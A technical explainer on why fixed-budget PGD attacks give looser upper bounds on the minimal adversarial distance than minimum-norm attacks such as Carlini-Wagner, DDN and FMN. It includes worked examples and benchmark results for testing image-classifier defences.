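# Why PGD can overestimate the distance to adversarial examples, and what this means for testing defences

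## Adversarial examples and the distance to the nearest one

An adversarial example is a valid input that a classifier labels wrongly, although it lies close to one the classifier labels correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. The paper shows photographs altered so slightly that the change is hard to see, all of which AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled as ostriches. More than a decade of defences has not removed the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network correctly labels 94.78% of test images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, but 0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

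A common measure of a model's robustness is the distance from an image to the nearest point that the model labels differently. Computing that distance exactly is intractable for most networks, so researchers estimate it with attacks, which are algorithms that search for adversarial examples. Two of the best known are projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for a misclassified point within a fixed distance of the image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to minimise the size of the change needed to cause a misclassification. PGD often gives a larger distance than Carlini-Wagner on the same model and image.

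### From pixels to a label

An image classifier maps pixel values to a class label. We write the image as a vector x of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a benchmark of greyscale handwritten digits, has d = 28 × 28 = 784. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. From here on, we call each of these values a pixel.

The network computes one score per class, Z_1(x), Z_2(x) and so on. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which one can read as probabilities:

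p_i(x) = exp(Z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(Z_j(x))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps them in the same order, so it never changes the prediction. The cross-entropy loss for the true class y is L(x, y) = −log p_y(x). In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while a gradient attack adjusts the pixels to raise it, with the weights fixed.

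A correct prediction can have a higher loss than a wrong one. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to three classes and the first is the true class, the prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. If it instead assigns 0.45 to the true class and 0.55 to another, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation δ is the vector that an attack adds to the image x. The result x + δ has to be an image too, so every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel at 0.95 can fall by up to 0.95 but rise by only 0.05.

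Three norms are in common use for the size of δ. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Here they are for two perturbations of a four-pixel image:

| δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. In high dimensions, the norms of a single perturbation also differ much more. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031, an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L1 norm of about 96. Croce and Hein (2021) accordingly use different customary budgets in *Mind the Box*: 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. A distance is therefore meaningless unless its norm is given. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness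 of Neural Networks* that none of the norms matches human perception perfectly, and they use them because most earlier work did.

### The minimal distance, and why attacks can only overestimate it

Let y be the true label of x. The minimal distance r∗(x) is the smallest norm of any δ for which x + δ is valid and misclassified:

r∗(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d and argmax_i Z_i(x + δ) ≠ y

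If the classifier already gets x wrong, δ = 0 qualifies and r∗(x) = 0.

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can calculate r∗(x) by hand. Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and the true class's logit exceeds the other by 3x_1 − 4x_2 + 1.2, which is 0.7 at x. The label flips once this lead drops below zero. Lowering the first pixel and raising the second by the same amount t cuts the lead by 7t, so t = 0.1 makes the logits equal, and r∗(x) is 0.1 in L∞. In L2, the smallest change is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 0.7/5 = 0.14, where 5 is the L2 norm of the weights (3, −4). In L1, the smallest change alters only the second pixel, which has the larger weight, and has size 0.7/4 = 0.175.

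A deep network has no such formula. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in nearly the form above, for the L2 norm and a chosen wrong label, and said it was hard to solve exactly. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss on the chosen label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss generally is not.

An attack that succeeds returns one particular perturbation, δ_a. It leaves the image valid and it changes the label, so it is one of the candidates over which r∗(x) is the minimum. Hence

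r∗(x) ≤ ‖δ_a‖

and the inequality holds however crude the attack was. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build their whole method of evaluation on it: they run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image, which is still only an upper bound. A reported distance can fall below r∗(x) only through a fault in the code, for instance if the attack returns an image with a pixel at 1.03.

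PGD and Carlini-Wagner thus both give upper bounds on r∗(x). Suppose that on some image PGD finds an adversarial example at an L∞ distance of 0.05 and Carlini-Wagner finds one at 0.04. Both bounds are correct, but the tighter one shows that r∗(x) is at most 0.04. "PGD overestimates the distance" means that its bound is looser than Carlini-Wagner's, which may itself be some way above r∗(x). In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verification program to find provably nearest adversarial examples for a very small MNIST network. In the 38 cases that the program finished in the L∞ norm, the Carlini-Wagner distances averaged 0.042, while the true minimum distances averaged 0.038.

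Showing that r∗(x) is at least some value requires proving that no closer adversarial example exists. Carlini and Wagner treat this as a separate and much harder way to evaluate a network. An attack that finds no adversarial example establishes neither an upper nor a lower bound on r∗(x).

### Robust accuracy

Most papers on defences report a percentage rather than a distance. Fix a norm and a budget ε, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use. The robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs whose minimal distance lies above it:

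RA(ε) = (number of inputs with r∗(x) > ε) / (number of inputs)

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary, or clean, accuracy, and plotting it for every ε gives the robustness curve. Since nobody has r∗(x), evaluators put the distance found by an attack in its place, and an overestimate of the distance turns into an overestimate of the accuracy. Take five images and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031:

| Image | r∗(x) | Distance found by the attack | Truly robust at ε | Counted as robust |
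|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| B | 0.010 | 0.015 | no | no |
| C | 0.025 | 0.035 | no | yes |
| D | 0.040 | 0.070 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.060 | 0.060 | yes | yes |

The true robust accuracy is 40%, but the measured one is 60%. Image C accounts for the whole difference, because ε falls between its minimal distance and the distance the attack found. The bound on image D is far looser but doesn't affect the measured accuracy at this budget, though it would at a budget of 0.05. A loose bound can therefore raise the measured accuracy but never lower it, and the size of the increase depends on the budget.

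In practice the inflation is sometimes slight. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, compared PGD with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, the robust accuracy under plain PGD was typically within 1% of that under AutoAttack. Both figures may still be too high, since AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues point out that an evaluator cannot tell from a high AutoAttack score alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

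### From a single gradient step to PGD

The attacks discussed here use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this family, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Treat the loss near x as linear, so that L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at x. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this expression is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry:

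x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so thousands of barely visible changes can add up to a large change in the output. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM fooled a maxout network, a type of deep network, on 89.4% of the test digits. For logistic regression, the linear approximation doesn't weaken the attack, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation of its size. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one long step in the initial direction can miss adversarial examples that a path with changes of direction would reach. Carlini and Wagner say that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example.

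Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the long step with many short ones and recomputed the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method clips the image after every step so that it stays both within ε of the original and within the pixel limits. PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is this iteration from a random starting point. For the L∞ norm it reads

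x_0 = clip(x + u), with each entry of u drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

x_{t+1} = clip( Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) ) )

Here Π is the projection onto the ball of radius ε around x, and clip sets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1. PGD raises the loss, but it is called projected gradient descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

PGD improves on FGSM by using the gradient at the current point, ∇_x L(x_t, y). It ignores the gradient's magnitude because, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, gradients at ordinary images are typically too small for efficient progress. Instead, PGD takes the step of length α that would increase the loss most if the loss were linear. In L∞, this step is α times the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry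 changes by exactly α. In L2, it is α times the gradient divided by its L2 norm. In L1, it would change only the pixel with the largest gradient entry, but practical versions spread the change over several pixels.

The projection Π moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. In L∞ this limits each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε; in L2 it shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer than that. The attack then clips each pixel to the valid range, 0 to 1. In L∞ the two operations together confine each pixel to the interval from the larger of 0 and x_i − ε to the smaller of 1 and x_i + ε, so their order does not matter. For example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a pixel that started at 0.95 and is now at 0.98 could move to 1.02, which is within the ball, but clipping would reduce it to 1. In L1, projecting onto the ball and then clipping can give a different result from projecting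 exactly onto the valid part of the ball. Croce and Hein proved that the result is never further from x than the exact projection and is often closer, so the attack cannot reach part of the permitted region.

The random start lets an evaluator run PGD several times on one image and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical configuration of 20 steps, α = ε/4 and three restarts. Using more steps and restarts can lower the measured accuracy. On the same defended MNIST network with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 93.2% with 40 steps from one start, but 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts. The first figure therefore overstated the network's robustness by at least 3.9 percentage points.

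### Adversarial training

The defence in that experiment was adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images in place of clean ones or alongside them. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a problem in two layers,

min over weights θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the images it produced. Because the maximum is only approximate, the procedure comes with no guarantee, but Maini and colleagues singled it out as a heuristic defence that had survived stronger attacks when many others had not. The attack used in training matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at large ε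 had no robustness to PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven PGD steps with ε = 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

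## What a distance read from PGD measures

When PGD succeeds with ε = 8/255, an evaluator can measure the perturbation it returns and report that size as the distance to an adversarial example. The figure is a valid upper bound on r∗(x), but it will usually be 8/255 or very close to it, whatever the model. This follows from the problem that PGD solves. A fixed-budget attack looks for

max over δ of L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

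whereas a minimum-norm attack such as Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest ‖δ‖ that changes the label. In the fixed-budget problem, the size of δ appears only as a limit. A perturbation of size ε counts as better than one a tenth as large if its loss is even slightly higher.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) points out that the fixed-budget problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem. Its constraints apply only to the perturbation δ, so an attack can enforce them by projecting and clipping after each gradient step. The minimum-norm problem also constrains the model's prediction, and no simple projection leads to the nearest misclassified point. The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces that constraint with a penalty term and has to search for the right weight.

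### Why PGD ends at the edge of the ball

A linear classifier with two classes receives a two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5). The true class leads by 1 at x, and a perturbation δ changes the lead to 1 − 3δ_1 − 4δ_2. The minimal L2 distance is 1/5 = 0.2, with δ = (0.12, 0.16). The minimal L∞ distance is 1/7, or about 0.143, with δ = (1/7, 1/7).

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−lead)), which rises whenever the lead falls. Both gradient entries are positive everywhere, so L∞ PGD raises both pixels at every step. With ε = 0.3, α = 0.075 and a start at x itself, the attack runs as follows:

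| Step | δ | Lead of the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | (0.075, 0.075) | 0.475 | 0.48 |
| 2 | (0.15, 0.15) | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| 3 | (0.225, 0.225) | −0.575 | 1.02 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.3) | −1.1 | 1.39 |

The label flips at the second step, but PGD continues because the loss is still rising. From the fourth step, the projection keeps the perturbation at (0.3, 0.3), which has an L∞ norm of 0.3, 2.1 times the minimum, and an L2 norm of 0.42. A random start leads to the same corner if the attack has enough steps. L2 PGD with ε = 0.3 returns (0.18, 0.24), which points in exactly the right direction but is 1.5 times as long as necessary.

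If the evaluator sets ε to 0.2 or 0.5 instead, the distance read from L∞ PGD is 0.2 or 0.5 for the same model and image. This is harmless when measuring robust accuracy at ε, which requires knowing only whether the attack found a misclassified point inside the ball, but it matters when someone compares the average size of PGD's perturbations with the average from Carlini-Wagner.

One remedy is to keep the smallest adversarial example found during the attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, does this for every attack because many implementations return only the last point. In the example, this would reduce the distance from 0.3 to 0.15. On a real image, it helps much less for L∞ PGD with a random start. If PGD draws 3,072 starting values uniformly between −ε and ε, the largest absolute value is on average 3072/3073 of ε. The perturbation therefore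 has an L∞ size of almost ε before the first step, unless the pixel limits reduce it.

### Distances in different norms

The comparison of 0.42 with 0.2 in the linear example also mixes two norms, since PGD searched in L∞ and 0.2 is the minimal L2 distance. The smallest L∞ perturbation, (1/7, 1/7), has an L2 length of 0.202, so the change of norm accounts for 0.002 of the gap. The other 0.222 comes from the fixed radius.

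In high dimensions, a difference in norm can account for nearly all of the gap between the distances two attacks report. A perturbation of L∞ size s can have an L2 length of up to s√d, which is 1.74 for a change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. An L2 attack that reports 0.6 on the same image may not have searched any better, because it was minimising a different quantity. Comparing the attacks in L∞ can mislead in the opposite direction. An L2 attack that concentrates a length of 0.5 on a single pixel has an L∞ size of 0.5, about 16 times 8/255.

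Results from one attack run in both norms show how large the effect is. Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, report median distances for their own minimum-norm attack, FMN. The fourth column below is the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the median L∞ distance:

| Network | Norm used in adversarial training | Median L∞ distance | Its largest possible L2 length | Median L2 distance |
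|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | L∞ | 0.339 | 9.5 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | L∞ | 0.032 | 1.77 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues | L2 | 0.024 | 1.33 | 0.91 |

The attack is the same throughout, but the ratio of the last two columns is 7.7, 2.9 and 1.5. Because the ratio depends on the model, no constant factor converts one norm into the other. Models can also rank differently in different norms. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and the one that came first in L∞ was in the bottom half in L1 and L2. A fair comparison of PGD with the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner therefore uses L2 steps and an L2 ball for PGD, and measures both results in L2.

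### Repeating PGD at different budgets

With the norms matched, the evaluator can use PGD to estimate r∗(x) by running it at a series of budgets and recording, for each image, the smallest budget at which it succeeds. This takes a lot of computation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes not having to restart for every ε as a clear advantage of minimum-norm attacks, since one distance per image gives the success rate at all budgets.

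The spacing of the grid also limits a sweep's precision. In the linear example, a sweep in steps of 0.05 fails at 0.05 and 0.10 and succeeds at 0.15, so it gives a distance of 0.15 instead of 0.143. For a whole test set, a sweep measures the robustness curve only at the tested budgets. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The lines are a reasonable estimate, but between the tested budgets they are not upper bounds on robust accuracy. If an attack leaves 60% accuracy at ε = 0.02 and 40% at 0.03, the accuracy at 0.025 is known only to be at most 60%, but the straight line gives 50%.

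Bisection makes better use of the runs. After a success at 0.3 in the linear example, the evaluator tries 0.15, which succeeds, then 0.075, which fails, then 0.1125, and so on. Six runs after the first, the smallest successful budget is 0.145 and the largest failed one is 0.141. Cinà and colleagues apply a similar search to every fixed-budget attack in their benchmark. They start at 1 in L2 or 1/255 in L∞, double ε after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one of each, and then bisect. The search uses ten runs, which share a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so PGD gets about 100 steps per run. For an image with a minimal L∞ distance just above 8/255, the first five runs would place that distance between 8/255 and 16/255, and the other five would narrow the interval to a width of 0.25/255.

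The step length has to shrink with the budget ε, or PGD will overshoot when ε is small. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) handles this in a bisection for universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool a model on many images. Its attack uses decaying steps whose sum is a fixed multiple of ε, and it reports the smallest perturbation that reached the required error rate at any point in the procedure.

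Bisection assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. The assumption holds for adversarial examples themselves, since every ball contains all the smaller balls around the same image. It need not hold for an attack that maximises cross-entropy. Consider an image whose only adjustable pixel is at 0.5, and three classes. When the pixel changes by δ, the true class leads class B by 0.1 − δ and class C by 3 + 10δ. B overtakes it when δ exceeds 0.1 and C when δ falls below −0.3, so the minimal distance is 0.1. The loss is convex in δ, so its maximum lies at one end of the permitted range:

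| ε | Loss at δ = +ε | Loss at δ = −ε | Point with the highest loss | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.69 | +0.15 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.84 | −0.25 | true class |
| 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.19 | −0.35 | C |

An attack that maximised the loss perfectly would thus succeed at a budget of 0.15, fail at 0.25 and succeed again at 0.35. It would fail at 0.25 because the loss is higher at −0.25, where both rivals score just below the true class, than at +0.25, where B scores just above it. A bisection that begins with a success at 0.5 next tries 0.25, fails, and never tries a smaller budget. It converges on 0.3, three times the minimal distance. A sweep that includes 0.15 avoids this mistake, provided the evaluator counts the image as broken at every budget from 0.15 upwards, even where the attack failed.

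Ordinary PGD can also miss an adversarial example because of where it starts, and this becomes more likely towards the end of a search over ε. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares PGD with exact minimal L∞ distances on MNIST. With one random start, PGD nearly always found an adversarial example when the minimal distance was small, but its success rate dropped significantly as that distance approached ε. Bisection moves ε down towards the minimal distance, where PGD is least reliable. If PGD fails there, the search returns a larger value, and a finer grid or more rounds of bisection will not correct it. More random starts at each ε can help.

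### Searching back towards the clean image

A fix that needs less computation starts from the adversarial example x′ that PGD has already found. The evaluator tests points x + t(x′ − x) for t between 0 and 1 and bisects for the smallest t at which the label is still wrong. Each test takes one forward pass and no gradient, and ten tests locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the distance from x to x′. In the linear example, the line from (0.3, 0.3) back to x crosses the boundary at t = 0.476, which gives (1/7, 1/7), the exact L∞ minimum. Pintor and colleagues use the same ten-step search to prepare a starting point for their attack, which can begin from an image of another class. The search moves that distant image close to the boundary first.

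The line search shortens the perturbation but doesn't change its direction. In the one-pixel example, PGD with ε = 0.35 can end at −0.35. A line search from there back to the image finds the boundary with C at −0.3 and misses the nearer boundary with B at +0.1. In thousands of dimensions, PGD chooses its direction by the loss at distance ε, and that direction need not cross the boundary at its closest point. It is safer to apply the line search to the success with the smallest ε in a sweep, because a smaller ball limits how far away the boundary it finds can be. In the one-pixel example, the run with ε = 0.15 ends on B's side, and the line search then gives 0.1.

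### Changing the radius during the attack

DDN and FMN search over ε during the attack. Like PGD, they take gradient steps and project, but after every step they shrink the radius if the current point is misclassified and enlarge it if not.

DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, is the L2 attack of Rony and colleagues. It starts at the clean image with a radius of 1. In each iteration, it

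1. computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and rescales it to length α;
2. adds the result to δ;
3. multiplies the radius by 0.95 if the previous point was adversarial, and by 1.05 otherwise;
4. rescales δ to exactly that radius and clips the pixels to their valid range.

The attack returns the shortest adversarial perturbation it finds. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run. On the linear example, ignoring the pixel limits, δ points in the right direction from the first step. The radius rises to 1.05, then falls by 5% a step until it reaches 0.203 at step 33. The next point, at 0.193, is no longer adversarial, so the radius goes back up to 0.2029. Each decrease followed by an increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, which brings the best result down to 0.2004 by step 45.

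Pintor and colleagues designed FMN, or fast minimum-norm, to extend the idea to other norms. Always stretching δ to the full radius works badly outside L2, particularly for sparse perturbations, so FMN shortens δ only if it lies outside the ball. It replaces cross-entropy with a margin loss, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it also estimates how far away the boundary is:

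new radius = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖_q

Here q is the dual norm, which is L2 for an L2 attack and L1 for an L∞ attack. In the linear example, the first estimate is 1/5 in L2 and 1/(3 + 4) = 1/7 in L∞, and both are exact. For a deep network, the formula is only a linear approximation, and FMN reapplies it at each new point. After the first success, the radius moves up and down by a shrinking percentage, so the oscillation around the boundary dies out.

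Scionis and colleagues have since made the same change to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Their variant uses the same kind of linear estimate to set the first radius, then shrinks or expands that radius for each image.

### How much of the gap comes from the fixed radius

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini-Wagner at its full setting of nine searches of up to 10,000 iterations each. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset on undefended networks and report these median L2 distances:

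| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Gradients computed by Carlini-Wagner | DDN, 100 gradients | DDN, 1,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.412 | 54,007 | 1.451 | 1.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | 0.398 | 21,309 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

DDN's median distance after 100 iterations was 3% larger than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, but 8% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 19% smaller on ImageNet. On ImageNet, DDN took ten minutes and Carlini-Wagner took 35 hours. When Rony and colleagues limited Carlini-Wagner to 100 iterations too, its best ImageNet median was 0.959, three times DDN's. DDN uses the same loss as PGD, the same rescaled gradient as L2 PGD and a similar projection. A moving radius can therefore replace Carlini-Wagner's penalty term, at least on undefended networks. However, DDN also shortens its steps as it runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of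 the radius.

The evidence from FMN covers defended networks. Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 queries (forward passes) per run, tried 10 to 16 settings or starting points for every image and kept the best result. The table gives median L2 distances, with the number of queries that each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final figure in brackets:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
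|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.41 (16) |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.23 (94) |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.78 (335) | 2.56 (15) | 2.50 (16) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.91 (33) | 0.91 (4) | 0.91 (7) |

On most of these networks, the three attacks differ by about a tenth or less. The exception is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where Carlini-Wagner's median is more than three times FMN's. The small budget partly explains this, because Carlini-Wagner divides it among nine searches. At the full setting, Rony and colleagues measured 2.11 for Carlini-Wagner on this network and 1.90 for DDN. Even 2.11 is far above FMN's 1.23. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median of 1.15 for another minimum-norm attack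 on the same network, against 3.24 for Carlini-Wagner.

The most direct test is to leave PGD as it is and search over ε from outside, as Cinà and colleagues did. They score an attack by comparing its robustness curve with that of an ideal attack, which takes the smallest distance found by any attack in the benchmark for each image. An attack that matches the ideal on every image scores 100%. These are the L2 scores on their five CIFAR-10 networks, in each case for the best of several implementations:

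| Network | PGD with a search over ε | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Certified defence | 68.9 | 60.3 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 87.3 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 93.9 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 80.3 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 94.9 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 |

On four of the five networks, PGD scored within a point of Carlini-Wagner or beat it. On the fifth, PGD scored eight points lower, but the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, scored 95.0. So most of PGD's apparent disadvantage in L2 disappears when the evaluator searches for the smallest successful budget. In L∞, the four best attacks on CIFAR-10 were all fixed-budget attacks run with this search.

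These scores are for the best implementations, though, and the choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. On the network in the last row, PGD scored 94.9 in one library and 29.4 in another, both with default settings and the same search over ε. Carlini-Wagner's scores ranged from 68.8 to 95.5.

Some of the difference between the two kinds of attack remains even when the radius cannot be the cause. Pintor and colleagues compared success rates at a single ε, so ending at the edge of the ball did not count against PGD. On ResNet18, an ImageNet network, PGD fooled the model on 61.7% of images in L2 and 51.0% in L∞, while FMN fooled it on 65.8% and 55.2%. On VGG16, the two attacks tied at 49.0% in L∞. Scionis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared groups of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack at the standard budgets. On 13 defended models, the robust accuracy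 measured with the minimum-norm attacks was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack in L2 and 0.6 lower in L1, but 0.2 higher in L∞.

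## How the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the nearest example

Gradient descent cannot work on the label directly, because the label stays constant until the image crosses a boundary and then jumps. In the minimum-norm problem, Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the label with a loss f that changes gradually and is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

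Because projection cannot enforce the condition on f, they drop it and add f to the distance, multiplied by a constant c > 0:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The constant c sets how much extra distance is worth adding for a given fall in f. Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a weighted sum of this kind, with cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner compared different losses, ways to choose c and ways to keep the pixel values valid.

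### The L2 objective

In the L2 attack, the attacker picks a target class t and uses the margin loss

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner maximum is the largest logit other than the target's. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target trails, and it stays at zero once the target draws level or leads. The full objective is

minimise over w: ‖ ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x ‖² + c · f( ½(tanh(w) + 1) )

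where w has one entry per pixel and ½(tanh(w) + 1) is the attacked image. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w, and the pixel limits need no separate constraint.

The confidence parameter κ determines how far past the boundary the attack goes. In the linear example of the previous section, the true class leads by 1 − 3δ_1 − 4δ_2, and the nearest adversarial example is at an L2 distance of 0.2. With κ = 0.5, f keeps falling until the target leads by 0.5, which happens at a distance of 1.5/5 = 0.3. An evaluator who wants the minimal distance should set κ = 0, as Carlini and Wagner did. They raised κ when they wanted adversarial examples that also fool a second model. Between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled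 off near 100%.

For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, the loss becomes max(Z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′), −κ), where y is the true class. Carlini and Wagner consider this faster than attacking every class in turn and keeping the closest result, but often less accurate. For example, suppose an image has one adjustable pixel, set at 0.5, and when that pixel changes by δ, the true class leads class B by 0.4 − δ and class C by 1 + 10δ. C overtakes the true class at δ = −0.1, so the minimal distance is 0.1. But B is the runner-up at the clean image, so the untargeted attack raises the pixel and finds an example of class B at distance 0.4. A targeted attack on C finds the nearer example. Cross-entropy weights each rival class by its probability and would also lower the pixel here, but it led PGD the wrong way in the previous section's three-class example, so neither loss reliably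 picks the nearer class.

### Choosing c

For the linear classifier, we can solve the L2 problem by hand if we ignore the pixel limits. While the target still trails, the gradient of the loss term has length 5c and that of the squared distance has length 2‖δ‖. They balance at ‖δ‖ = 2.5c, unless δ reaches the boundary first:

| c | Best δ | Length | Remaining lead of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
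| 0.02 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0 |

When c is below 0.08, the attack fails because crossing the boundary would increase the distance term by more than it reduces the loss term. For any c of at least 0.08, the solution is exactly the nearest adversarial example.

On a deep network, a large c is a problem because gradient descent may not find the best solution. At c = 8, just short of the boundary, the loss term's gradient has length 40 and the distance term's only 0.4. The distance term then has almost no influence on the direction, and the attack moves wherever f falls fastest. On a linear classifier this is also the shortest way to the boundary, but in a deep network it can lead to a distant part of it. Once the point has crossed, f is flat, and the distance term pulls the point back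 towards x until it returns to the part of the boundary where it crossed. It can settle there even if another part is nearer to x.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations. The smallest c that worked was often the best. It gave a distance within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

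They look for this value with a modified binary search. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the report on the ART software library, describes a slightly simplified version. The search doubles c after each failure until the attack first succeeds. Each later run tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. In the linear example, if the search starts at 0.03, the attack fails there and at 0.06, succeeds at 0.12 and 0.09, fails at 0.075 and succeeds at 0.0825. The attack returns the closest adversarial example from any of the runs.

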